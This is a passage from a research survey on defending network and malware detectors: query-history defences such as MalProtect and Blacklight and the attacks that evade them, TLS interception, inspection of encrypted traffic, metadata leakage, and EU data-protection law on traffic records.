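*A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) tests three detectors retrained on the original training data plus denial-of-service records in which a generator had altered five features. A random forest caught 100% of attacks with five altered features and 96.9% of those with nine. The second detector caught 99.9% and 80.0%, and the weakest caught only 58.5% and 16.3%. Retraining on generated attacks can therefore help, but how much depends heavily on the detector.

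These results don't measure false alarms. The reported F1 scores imply perfect precision in every test, even for the weakest model, which suggests that the test sets contained only attacks. On such sets, a detector that flagged all traffic would score 100%. The generator also altered features rather than packets, so an intruder might not be able to produce the same records. An adaptive attacker could also choose alterations that the generator never made.

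The gain in that experiment came from deliberately evasive records, which engineers can make from attacks staged on a testbed. Synthetic copies of ordinary users' traffic serve a different purpose. None of these studies measured whether adding such copies makes a detector harder to evade.

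## Keeping a history of queries to catch attackers who probe the detector

An attacker who can submit files to a malware classifier and see its answers can keep altering a malicious file until the classifier labels it harmless. The defences in the previous sections change how a detector learns, but they don't detect this kind of probing. A stateful defence keeps a history of past queries, most of them from people who are not attacking anything, and searches it for sequences that resemble an attack.

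### How an attacker probes a classifier

Suppose an attacker has written an Android app that steals text messages. A scanning service extracts the app's features, such as the permissions it requests, the libraries it uses and the network addresses in its code, and records each one as present (1) or absent (0). The classifier labels the app malware. The attacker then copies some code from a harmless app into a part of the malicious one that never runs, which makes its features look slightly more harmless, and submits the new version. The attacker repeats this until the classifier labels the app harmless. This query attack requires knowing almost nothing about the model except the labels it returns.

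In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) ran such attacks against six classifiers that already had another defence, such as adversarial training. On average, the attacks evaded the classifiers more than 70% of the time, usually with 100 queries or fewer.

The sign of an attack is a series of queries for nearly the same app. A defender who judges each query alone cannot see this repetition, and any one version mixes suspicious and ordinary features, as many legitimate apps do.

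### How MalProtect looks for the pattern

MalProtect sits in front of the classifier and keeps the last 10,000 queries, whoever sent them. Each new query pushes out the oldest. The program then scores the new query with several indicators:

- The first measures how closely the query resembles the most similar one in the history.
- The second counts how many features it shares with any past query. An attacker can add harmless features in bulk to make two versions look different, but the features that do the damage usually have to stay.
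- Two more check whether the query has unusually many features, compared with the training data and with the history.
- The last two measure how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the query. Unfamiliar combinations of features produce a large error, which suggests an artificial file. MalProtect compares this error with the training data and with the history.

Let d be the number of features in which the query differs from its nearest match in the history, and s the largest number it shares with any past query. A bar marks the average for pairs of training samples. The first two scores are

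$$S_1 = \frac{\bar d - d}{\bar d}, \qquad S_2 = \frac{s - \bar s}{\bar s}$$

In this invented example, training apps average 60 features, and a typical pair shares 30 features and differs in 60. The attacker's original app has 48 features and is already in the history.

| New version | Differs in | S₁ | Shares | S₂ | Total features | Excess over average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 harmless features | 3 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.60 | 51 | −15% |
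| Adds 50 harmless features | 50 | 0.17 | 48 | 0.60 | 98 | +63% |

A defence that only measured distance would catch the first version but probably miss the second, which stands out for its shared features and its size. MalProtect passes all the scores to a decision model, either a logistic regression or a small neural network, which Rashid and Such trained on more than 1,000 simulated examples. If the decision model predicts an attack, the service returns "malware" regardless of the classifier's output, so the attacker gets no direct sign of the defence.

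The next table gives average evasion rates for an attacker who has the classifier's training data but not its parameters. The older defences also keep a history, but they rely on similarity or on how queries are distributed.

| Dataset | No history | Best older stateful defence | MalProtect | Queries before MalProtect detects the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 37.5% | 13% | About 6 |
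| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 19.3% | 5% | About 6 |
| DREBIN (Android) | 91% | 62.0% | 6% | About 2 |

The paper's main claim is a relative reduction in evasion of more than 80%, and its results support this on all three datasets. Accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial queries stayed above 90%, and false positives stayed close to those of the unprotected classifier.

These are early results from the defence's own designers. The attacks altered lists of features rather than working apps. The legitimate queries were distinct samples drawn at random, whereas a real service also receives successive builds from the same developer, which look much like a query attack. Rashid and Such tested an attacker who knew how MalProtect works and removed some features at each step to look more normal. Evasion barely rose, but they designed that strategy by hand, and a better one may exist.

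No independent re-test of MalProtect seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a study of malware detection in computer memory, still cites it as an example of the rigour the field expects. Attacks have since improved. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) showed that many earlier attacks on Android detectors produce apps that no longer work, and introduced an attack that checks whether the altered app still behaves like the original. The new attack evaded four detectors at high rates within a few queries and roughly halved detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal. An attack that needs fewer queries leaves less of a pattern to find. This one also disguises features rather than only adding them, which could weaken the indicator that counts shared features.

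### What the history contains

MalProtect stores a list of features for each query rather than the file itself. For an app, the list covers the libraries it uses, the system functions it calls, its permissions and the network addresses in its code. The list can record only features already in the classifier's feature set. If a company's internal app contains the address of a private server that never appeared in the training data, the list omits it. A service that also keeps the submitted files retains all their contents, including that address.

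Rashid and Such say that storing 10,000 queries takes about 0.08 megabytes, or 8 bytes per query. That is too little to record which of 10,000 or more features a file has, so the real history is probably larger.

Someone who steals the history can still check it for a particular app by extracting the features of their own copy and looking for the same list of features. A match suggests that somebody submitted that app, though MalProtect's history need not show who.

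Shared scanning services also pass submissions on deliberately. Massidda, Soi and Giacinto (2026), in *Don't Trust Us*, collected 52,613 Android apps from VirusTotal by searching by the date each first appeared there, then selected 29,549 that no scanner had flagged. This was ordinary research use, and nothing suggests that any of the apps were confidential. But a company that uploads an unreleased app to check it for malware may be giving it to strangers, whether or not the service keeps a query history.

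### Three ways to store past queries

The earliest design, proposed for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), keeps a separate history of queries for each account. A neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the service bans the account if a new image's list is too close, on average, to the 50 nearest lists in that account's history. An attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues succeeded at least 98% of the time with between 2 and 21 accounts, depending on the attack.

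A pooled history such as MalProtect's closes that loophole by comparing each query with everybody's.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed *Blacklight* for images. It also pools queries but stores only hashes, scrambled values that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

1. Round each pixel value, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Slide a window of 20 or 50 values along the image and hash the contents at every position, together with a secret random value called a salt.
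3. Sort the hashes and keep 50 from one end of the list as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

A small alteration changes only some of the windows, so two versions of an image usually share most of their fingerprints. Blacklight stopped all five attacks in its designers' tests, typically detecting them within 2 to 7 queries. The fingerprints of a million images take up about 2 gigabytes.

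| Design | What the operator stores | Do extra accounts defeat it? | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-account history | A numerical summary of each query, under the sender's account | Yes | Which accounts sent similar items, and whether a given account sent a known item |
| Pooled history (MalProtect) | The features of recent files | No | The features of each file, and whether anybody sent a known file |
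| Hashed fingerprints (Blacklight) | 50 salted hashes per image | No | With the salt, whether anybody sent a known image; without it, very little |

Hashing could protect a malware history too. If the operator replaced each feature with a salted hash, MalProtect could still count how many features two files share. But the protection would depend entirely on the salt. The datasets in the experiments have at most 58,975 features, and a thief with the salt could hash all of them in under a second and read the history. Network addresses are only slightly harder to recover, since there are about four billion IPv4 addresses. Li and colleagues replace the salt whenever they clear the store, usually once a day. If the operator also destroys the old salt, fingerprints that leaked earlier become almost useless.

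### Users can query the history too

Ordinary users, as well as thieves, can learn from a pooled store. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that any user of Blacklight can find out whether somebody else has submitted an image by submitting the same image themselves. If the service rejects it, a very similar image is already in the store. They tested this on 1,000 images that had gone through the system and 1,000 that had not, and classified every one correctly.

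Hashing does not help, and encrypting the store would not either, because the information leaks through the service's answer. The attacker needs a copy of the item, so the attack cannot reveal an unknown file. But an intruder who has planted malware in a hospital has a copy, and could use a similar test on a malware scanner to learn that the hospital has found the malware and sent it for analysis.

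A per-account history avoids this leak but cannot stop an attacker with many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this as a direct conflict between privacy and security. They suggest, but did not try, having the service reject a query only after a random number of similar ones, which would make a single test less informative. MalProtect may leak less than Blacklight because it weighs several indicators and never openly rejects a query, but a user could still test for a leak by submitting a harmless app and seeing whether the answer is "malware".

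Feng and colleagues used the same signal, the service's rejections, to evade the defence. Their method, OARS, first submits altered copies of an image and counts the rejections. If too many are rejected, the attacker makes larger alterations, and otherwise smaller ones, until they find the smallest alteration that usually gets through. The attack then proceeds with steps of that size and replaces any query that the service rejects.

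Six standard attacks had never succeeded against Blacklight in their tests. With OARS, at least one attack succeeded 98% of the time or more on each of three image datasets. Raising Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased false positives from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection that show why tuning has limited value. A threshold that catches more attack queries also catches more innocent ones.

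One of the defences that OARS broke, IIoT-SDA, protects a malware classifier for industrial devices, and three of the six attacks reached a 100% success rate against it. That classifier treats a program's bytes as a picture, and changing the picture freely would usually break the program, so the result is weak evidence about attacks with working malware. Feng and colleagues did not test MalProtect. It answers "malware" when it detects an attack, which would make detections harder to recognise, but an attacker could practise on harmless apps, where a sudden change of verdict would reveal the defence.

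### How long to keep the history

Suppose a service deletes each query after 7 days, and an attacker sends one query a day for 30 days. If the service needs only one close match, as in Blacklight, it can flag the second query because the first is still stored. IIoT-SDA instead averages the distance to the 11 nearest queries from the same account. The store never holds more than seven of the attacker's earlier versions, so at least four of the 11 must be other queries. If the attacker has also submitted unrelated files, the average may look normal.

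To escape a rule that needs only one match, the attacker has to wait for each query to expire before sending the next. A 7-day store therefore limits the attacker to five queries in 30 days. The table compares three retention periods for a service that receives 50,000 files a day.

| Queries kept for | Unseen queries in 30 days | Time for a 20-query attack | Files represented in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
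| 1 day | 30 | 19 days | 50,000 |
| 7 days | 5 | 133 days | 350,000 |
| 30 days | 1 | 570 days | 1,500,000 |

Keeping queries for longer slows the attacker and enlarges the store in the same proportion, and the operator needs a lawful basis for keeping any of them. Whether a retention period is long enough depends on how many queries an attack needs. Li and colleagues clear Blacklight's store every day and calculate that the fastest attack would still take about three years, because it needs more than 1,000 queries. With the same daily clearing, an attack on a malware classifier that needs 100 queries would take just over three months.

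MalProtect limits its history by number of queries instead of by time. At 50,000 files a day, a history of 10,000 queries covers less than five hours, so an attacker who sends one query every five hours could make 144 attempts in 30 days without any two being in the history together. Rashid and Such acknowledge this weakness but consider the attack less practical, since the attacker would have to know the history's size and take the time.

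An operator might get most of the benefit by storing only the files it flags as malware. In a typical query attack on a malware classifier, the classifier flags every version of the file except the last. The service could compare each new file with the store before answering, then keep the file for 30 days if it is flagged and delete it at once if not. If the service flags a tenth of submissions, the store shrinks from 1.5 million files to 150,000, few of them from ordinary users. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would miss an attacker who starts from a harmless file and works towards a malicious one.

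### Detecting malware without collecting user data

Some of MalProtect's indicators don't use the query history. The indicator that most influenced its decisions was the autoencoder's error compared with the training data, which depends only on the new query. Only the first two indicators need the features of individual past files, and Rashid and Such found the similarity indicators less influential. Spacing out queries would not help an attacker against the indicators that don't use the history. Running MalProtect with those indicators alone would show how much protection the stored queries add.

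Engineers can also train a detector so that attackers need more queries to evade it. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, repeatedly trained a detector against an attacker that kept adapting to it. In tests on three malware families, the average number of queries needed for a successful evasion rose by up to two orders of magnitude. This method doesn't require keeping a record of anyone's queries, but adversarial training may make the model leak more about its training data, as it did in the image experiments.

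The Android pipeline that Massidda and colleagues published in June 2026 goes further and is designed to avoid personal data altogether. It extracts features only from the app file and excludes device identifiers, location and records of how people use their apps. A classifier with two thresholds labels each app harmless, malicious or uncertain. Uncertain apps go to ANY.RUN, an outside service that runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no user data. On apps from the last quarter of 2025, the classifier labelled 6.7% uncertain and reached an F1 of 0.87 on the rest.

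The sandbox was much less reliable. When it ran automatically, it found no threat in 39 of 50 malicious apps. When a person operated the apps, it flagged 40 of the 50 as malicious or suspicious, but it also flagged 39 of 50 harmless ones. Sending apps to an outside company also exposes their code, and Massidda and colleagues suggest operators could host the sandbox themselves.

The pipeline as described keeps no query history, so it would evaluate each version of a probing attacker's app separately. Its rules forbid combining data in a way that links observations to a user or device, so it can't keep a history for each account. The rules seem to allow a pooled history without account names.

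An app that an attacker gradually moves from "malware" to "harmless" will probably pass through the uncertain band, so the operator could watch for a sudden rise in uncertain apps while storing only a daily count. However, a patient attacker would barely change that count, and one who adds many features at once might skip the band entirely.

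## Reading encrypted traffic, or detecting attacks without reading it

Most of the traffic that reaches a network detector is encrypted, so the detector cannot read it directly, as a malware classifier can read a submitted file. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, hides the payload but leaves addresses, packet sizes and timing visible. A company can limit its detector to this metadata, though an intruder can disguise it with padding and delays. Alternatively, the company can decrypt the traffic and read what its employees send. Researchers have also built systems that search or classify traffic without decrypting it, but so far these either recognise only known keywords or are too slow for a busy network.

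### Disguising sizes and timing

*Tracing the Chain* (2026) tests a detector for stepping-stone attacks, in which an intruder relays a connection through several hacked machines to hide its origin. The detector looks for connections whose packets are similar enough to suggest that they belong to the same chain. The researchers disguised traffic from SSH, a protocol for remote logins, by inserting dummy packets of realistic sizes and delaying some of the packets. Dummy packets combined with light delays, applied with a probability of 25%, made both of their models perform much worse. With heavy delays, applied with a probability of 75%, performance collapsed. Delays also slow the intruder down, but this matters little for tasks such as copying files overnight.

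*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* presents NetMasquerade, an attack that learns by trial and error to make malicious traffic resemble harmless traffic. It does not need access to the detector's training data or parameters.

*NetGuise* (2026) measures how much a defender gains by watching a connection for longer. It attacks censors' traffic classifiers, which, like intrusion detectors, rely on packet sizes, directions and timing. The attack alters only the first 30 packets of a connection.

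| Packets the classifier sees | F1 on unaltered traffic | Evasion rates (two measures) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97.2% | 82.4% and 90.2% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 43.6% and 68.7% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 26.1% and 46.4% |

The longer window helped because the later packets were unaltered. An adaptive attacker could alter those too, but the test did not include one. Watching 100 packets also delays the verdict and gives the operator a more detailed record of each user's connection.

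Zaro's experiments showed that detectors that use metadata are not always easy to fool. Much depends on how far an intruder can stretch a connection before the attack stops working. *NOS-Gate* (2026), which presents a detector for home gateways that reads no payloads, therefore sets explicit limits on how much an attacker may change packet sizes and timing.

### How an interception proxy decrypts traffic

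A company that wants to inspect payloads can install an interception proxy at its internet gateway. TLS is designed to prevent this. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the browser trusts, and an impostor normally cannot produce one. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, explain how companies get around this protection:

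1. An administrator adds the proxy's own signing certificate to the list that every company computer trusts.
2. When the employee opens the fertility clinic's portal, the proxy answers in the clinic's place. It creates a certificate for the clinic's domain on the spot and signs it.
3. The browser accepts the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection to the proxy.
4. The proxy opens another encrypted connection to the real clinic.
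5. The proxy decrypts whatever arrives on either connection, inspects it, encrypts it again and passes it on.

The browser shows no warning, so the employee would notice the interception only if she examined the certificate. A detector behind the proxy can read the full payload, including her medical records, and so can anyone who breaks into the proxy. Bursztein notes in *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* that antivirus programs and some password-stealing malware use the same technique on a user's own computer.

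The proxy also determines how secure the connection to the clinic is. If it doesn't check the clinic's certificate properly, an outsider could impersonate the clinic and the browser could not detect it.

### How common interception is and what it did to security

A website can often detect a proxy by comparing the browser named in a request with the list of options that begins the encrypted connection, which is typical of the software that opened it. If the request names Firefox but the options do not match Firefox, something probably intercepted the connection. Durumeric and colleagues applied this test to nearly eight billion connections over one week. Proxies or other software had intercepted 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a group of shopping sites and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare, which delivers content for many websites.

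Network devices such as the company's proxy often weakened the encryption. Of the connections they intercepted, 62% were less secure than the browser's own connection would have been, and 58% had severe vulnerabilities. The researchers also tested 12 corporate products with default settings. Eleven exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe vulnerabilities such as faulty certificate checks.

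The share of all intercepted connections that became less secure is less certain. The paper reports 97% for those to Firefox's servers, while Bursztein, one of its authors, gives 65% in a summary of the same study.

These measurements describe products from 2016, and newer data mainly measure how common interception is rather than how it affects security. In 2019, Cloudflare suspected interception in about 16% of its traffic, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers aiming to make MITMEngine more accurate and flexible*. *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 42.75 million intercepted connections in a year of university traffic ending in August 2021. Certificates from security and network companies accounted for 95% of them. The study gives no overall interception rate, and neither source establishes whether current proxies are safer. *HTTPS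 Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises organisations that need interception to confirm that their product validates certificates correctly.

### Searching for keywords without decrypting

*BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan and colleagues, 2015) lets a network device search encrypted traffic for the keywords in attack rules. The employee's computer and the clinic's server both need modified software that sends encrypted tokens alongside their ordinary TLS traffic, and the device can search those tokens.

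Suppose a rule looks for "/shell.php", a file that intruders use to control a web server. The sender cuts its text into overlapping eight-character tokens, such as "GET /she" and "ET /shel". The keyword has ten characters, too many for one token, so the device looks for both "/shell.p" and "hell.php".

The sender encrypts each token t with a key k that the device does not have, using the standard cipher AES twice:

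$$c = \mathrm{AES}_{\mathrm{AES}_k(t)}(\text{salt}) \bmod 2^{40}$$

The device holds AES_k(r) for each keyword piece r. It uses this value to encrypt the same salt and checks whether the result equals c. If the token is not a keyword, the device cannot work out what it is. The salt changes each time a token repeats, so the device cannot count how often a user writes the same word. The device stores the encrypted keywords in a search tree so it can quickly check a token against thousands of them.

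Getting AES_k(r) to the device is harder. The device must not learn the key that the two computers share, and the computers must not learn the device's keywords, because an attacker who knew them could avoid detection. BlindBox solves this with garbled circuits, which are scrambled programs that each work for only one input. Both computers build the same circuit for each keyword piece, and the device runs it to get the encrypted piece. The circuit also checks that a trusted rule provider signed the keyword, so the device's operator cannot add its own keywords.

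Set-up took 0.65 seconds for 10 keywords, 9.5 seconds for 1,000 and 97 seconds for a typical set of 3,000 rules, which contains about 10,000 keywords. Each circuit takes up 599 kilobytes, so each computer sends about 6 gigabytes for 10,000 keywords. Set-up repeats for every new connection. After set-up, the device inspected traffic at 166 megabits per second, about twice as fast as the ordinary detector Snort on the same traffic.

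BlindBox has three protocols, which support different kinds of rules.

| Protocol | What a rule may contain | Share of intrusion rules supported | What the device learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One keyword | 0% to 5% | Where keywords occur |
| II | Several keywords and their positions | 29% to 67% | Where keywords occur |
| III | Also complex patterns and scripts | 100% | The whole connection, if any keyword matches |

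Protocol III hides the TLS key inside the encrypted tokens, so that a keyword match lets the device recover it. Protocol III is more selective than an interception proxy, which must join a connection at the start, before it has any sign of an attack. But a keyword in the clinic upload would expose all the medical records, even if the complete rule did not match. Sherry and colleagues did not measure how many harmless connections Protocol III would open. If 1% of 2 million daily connections contained a keyword, the device could read 20,000 connections a day.

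The privacy BlindBox offers also depends on who writes the rules. A company that controlled both the device and the rule provider could add the clinic's name as a keyword and find out which employees wrote to it. Sherry and colleagues warn against using BlindBox in such cases.

BlindBox also requires at least one end of the connection to be honest, because it relies on the recipient to check that the sender's tokens match the real traffic. An intruder who copies files from a hacked machine to their own server controls both ends, so the tokens don't get an honest check. Ordinary payload inspection can also miss the stolen files if the intruder encrypts them first, but metadata may still reveal a large upload.

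### Faster set-up, slower tokens

Later systems tried to remove the long setup. PrivDPI (2019) lets connections reuse earlier work, but in 2021 researchers showed that its rule provider could compromise users' privacy and proposed P2DPI as a replacement.

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *PrivBox*, then found a similar flaw in P2DPI. Its rule provider can turn the encrypted form of one keyword into a valid encrypted form of another, and can therefore search for content that the protocol should keep private. PrivBox prevents this by giving each encrypted keyword r the form

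$$g^{\,a F_1(r) + b F_2(r)}$$

where g is a public number, F₁ and F₂ are functions of the keyword, and a and b are secrets. Nobody can create a new encrypted keyword without both secrets, and neither the rule provider nor the device has both.

The next table compares its costs with BlindBox's. The two teams used different hardware, so only the large differences mean much.

| Cost with 3,000 rules | BlindBox | PrivBox |
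|---|---|---|
| Set-up for the first connection | 97 seconds | Under 1 second on the user's side |
| Encrypting one token | 0.07 microseconds | About 214 microseconds |
| Checking one token | 0.14 microseconds | About 341 microseconds |

PrivBox prepared the rules for ten later connections in only 45.6 milliseconds in total. But it encrypts only 4,672 tokens per second, which is very slow for large transfers. At one token per byte, encrypting the clinic upload of about 12.9 million bytes would take about 46 minutes, while BlindBox would take less than a second. The sender could shorten this by skipping images, as Sherry and colleagues suggest, or by reusing work on repeated tokens. Wu and colleagues recommend PrivBox for short, frequent connections with many repeated tokens.

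### Running a classifier on encrypted inputs

None of these systems runs a learned classifier. A keyword search checks whether two strings are identical, whereas a classifier combines many features and depends on the size of each. BlindBox's encryption removes that information by design, since tokens that differ by one letter produce unrelated values. A model could use keyword matches as features, but those matches would cover only strings that someone had already put in a rule.

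Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. If a simple model has weights w_i and a constant b, a server can compute the encrypted score s from encrypted features x_i:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(s) = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(x_i) + b$$

Only the holder of the key can decrypt the score. This kind of encryption handles only addition and multiplication efficiently, so engineers usually replace neural network functions such as ReLU with polynomials. Even simple models need considerably more computation. *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, ran about 1,000 times slower on encrypted inputs, with no significant change in accuracy.

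Two studies apply the technique to intrusion detection. In *Privacy-Preserving Cyberattack Detection in Blockchain-Based IoT Systems Using AI and Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), classifying 400 encrypted samples took about 2.5 minutes on the most powerful machine and nearly 5 minutes on the others. The fastest machine processed about 2.4 samples per second, or 207,000 a day. A network that produces 2 million flow records a day would need about ten such machines, and more at busy times. The employee's three-minute upload could be over before the detector finished a batch.

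*Homomorphic Encryption-Enabled Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection in Resource-Constrained IoV Networks* (2024) reports about 91.8% accuracy for a detector in connected vehicles, nearly the same with and without encryption. Detection of injection attacks fell somewhat with encryption but remained at 88%. The comparison suggests that encryption itself does little harm, but the study's formula makes the 91.8% look better than it is, because it also gives credit for correctly ruling out the classes a record doesn't belong to. With six equally common classes, a detector that gave every record the same label would score 72%.

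Homomorphic encryption doesn't let a gateway analyse ordinary TLS traffic. A system that can already read the traffic must first compute the features and encrypt them. If an employee's computer does this, malware on it could submit false features. If the company's proxy does it, the proxy has to read her traffic. The method is therefore most useful when a company wants an outside firm to run the detector without letting that firm read its users' data.

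Secure hardware is a faster alternative. It decrypts the traffic inside an enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to inspect, and ordinary software can analyse it there. Wu and colleagues cite one such system, LightBox, that handles up to 10 gigabits per second. An enclave could in principle run a learned detector at a practical speed, but users would have to trust the hardware, and attackers have found ways to extract information from enclaves.

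### Detecting attacks from metadata alone

*PLM-NIDS* (Sharma, 2026) tests how much a detector can learn from packet headers. The system represents each packet as nine tokens covering features such as direction, size, timing, TTL and ports, but not addresses or payloads. A language model learns to predict the next token in harmless traffic, then flags connections whose tokens it predicts poorly. A later version also learns from labelled attacks.

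On CIC-IDS2017, the later version flagged 42% of the connections labelled as attacks and 5% of those labelled as harmless. Its ROC AUC was 0.75, where random guessing scores 0.5. Another headline score, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.94, but random guessing scores 0.83 on this test because 83% of the connections are labelled as attacks.

Those labels are a serious problem because Sharma labelled all of Monday's traffic as harmless and all traffic on the other four days as attacks, even though much of it was harmless. Sharma acknowledges that this adds noise to the labels, and the daily figures for the version trained without attack labels show how much it matters.

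| Day | Attacks | Actual share of attacks | Share of connections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Password guessing | 1.7% | 9% |
| Wednesday | Mostly denial of service | 68% | 54% |
| Thursday | Web attacks, infiltration | 16% | 23% |
| Friday | Botnet, port scans, denial of service | 20% | 54% |

Sharma treats the last column as the detection rate. But if attacks made up only 1.7% of Tuesday's connections and the detector flagged 9%, at least four in five alerts were false. By the same calculation, at least 63% of Friday's alerts were false. The reported precision of 97.7% therefore does not show that an analyst could trust the alerts, and the results do not show how well the detector recognises any of these attacks. Repeating the test with a label for each connection would answer both questions.

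Other classifiers for encrypted traffic have been trained on data that is mostly unencrypted. *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, a 2025 review by Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, found no encryption in 98.9% of sessions in one popular dataset and 94.7% of sessions in another, which is used for malware detection. A model trained on this data could have learned to rely on payloads that would be encrypted on a modern network.

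The review also describes shortcuts in data that is actually encrypted. The opening message of a TLS connection usually contains the website's name, and researchers often use that name to label the traffic. If they leave the name in the input, the model can read the label directly from it. When packets from one connection appear in both the training and test data, the model can match them by their sequence numbers. With TLS 1.3, the current version, the encrypted content should reveal nothing except its length. The review covers models that read raw packet bytes, so it does not rule out detecting attacks from packet sizes and timing.

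### What metadata reveals about users

A detector that never reads payloads can still reveal which site someone visited, such as a clinic's. Even if the clinic's site shares its IP address with others, the first TLS message usually includes the site's name. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer option, hides the name but not the address.

Packet sizes and timing can identify a site even without its name or address. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) cites earlier studies that recognised websites with 91% to 95% accuracy and apps with more than 90%. The website results come from closed tests, in which the user visits only sites the classifier was trained on. On the open internet, an observer has to distinguish a target site from many unfamiliar ones.

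Liu and colleagues also prove that some leakage is unavoidable if a network has to be efficient. Let X be what the user is doing and Y what an observer measures. The information that Y gives about X, in bits, is at least

$$I(X;Y) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{\rho\,(\Delta - 2LC)}{2}\right)^2$$

Here Δ is how much some average property of the traffic differs between two activities, C is how much the network disturbs the traffic, L is how sensitive the property is to that disturbance, and ρ is the share of the difference that reaches the observer. The bound applies only if Δ is greater than 2LC. With Δ = 0.6, C = 0.1 and L = ρ = 1, it guarantees a leak of at least about 0.03 bits, whereas telling two equally likely activities apart with certainty takes 1 bit. The theorem therefore shows that some information leaks, but the experiments are better evidence that the leak is large.

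Users can reduce how much their encrypted traffic reveals by padding and delaying it. C. Liu and colleagues cite one defence that lowered the accuracy of website recognition to 48.3% and used 18% more bandwidth. An intruder can use the same techniques to evade a detector. If many employees adopted them for privacy, a detector that relies on the size and timing of traffic would be less able to distinguish their traffic from a disguised attack.

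## What European and US law allows a defender to collect and keep

Traffic metadata can show which websites a person visits, so even a company that never decrypts anything must consider data protection law. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It allows organisations to process such information for network security, but they must be able to justify what they collect and how long they keep it. The US has no general federal equivalent, and its main rule for defenders concerns what they share.

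### When traffic data are personal data

The flow record of the employee's upload to the fertility clinic doesn't contain her name, but her company can identify her from its log of address assignments. It is less obvious whether the record is personal data for someone without that log.

The leading case is *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Breyer, a German politician, sued the German government because its websites stored visitors' IP addresses after each visit in order to trace and repel attacks. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that an internet provider reassigns them from time to time, so only the provider knew who had used one at a given moment. The Court of Justice of the EU held that such an address is personal data for the website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help. German law appeared to offer such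 means, since after an attack the operator could go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider. The address would not be personal data if identifying the visitor were illegal or took so much effort that the risk of identification was insignificant.

The Court took the same approach to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, with the key kept separately. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the SRB could match to names. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB, the Court held that such data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances, and that their status for a recipient depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. The SRB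 still had to tell the shareholders and creditors, when it collected their comments, who would receive their data, because the data were personal for the SRB at that point.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied these judgments in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, so the wording may change. Under the draft, a company that processes data on another's instructions must treat the data as personal if they are personal for the company giving the instructions. The table shows how this rule applies to the clinic upload.

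| Who holds the record | How they could identify the employee | Personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | From its log of address assignments | Yes |
| A vendor that runs the detector on the employer's instructions | The employer can identify her, which is enough | Yes |
| An independent research institute with pseudonymised records | By reversing the pseudonyms or finding outside information | Depends on how hard that is |
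| A reader of the company's published daily traffic totals | Normally they could not | Usually not |

The research institute is the difficult case. An attacker who recognises one of their own connections in the capture can work outwards from it to undo CryptoPAn's pseudonyms. Under the draft, organisations should consider criminals and dishonest employees where these might realistically get the data, and should not rely on a recipient's lack of motive. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protection but does not count as a legal prohibition. If only some of the people in a dataset remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the organisation handles their data separately.

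The draft defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name, and an IP address or a device's hardware address can be enough. A detector that blocks one employee's laptop therefore identifies that employee in the draft's sense.

### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), one amendment would have changed the GDPR's definition to say that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual by means it is reasonably likely to use. The Court held something similar in EDPS v SRB, but regulators thought the amendment went further. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*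 quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

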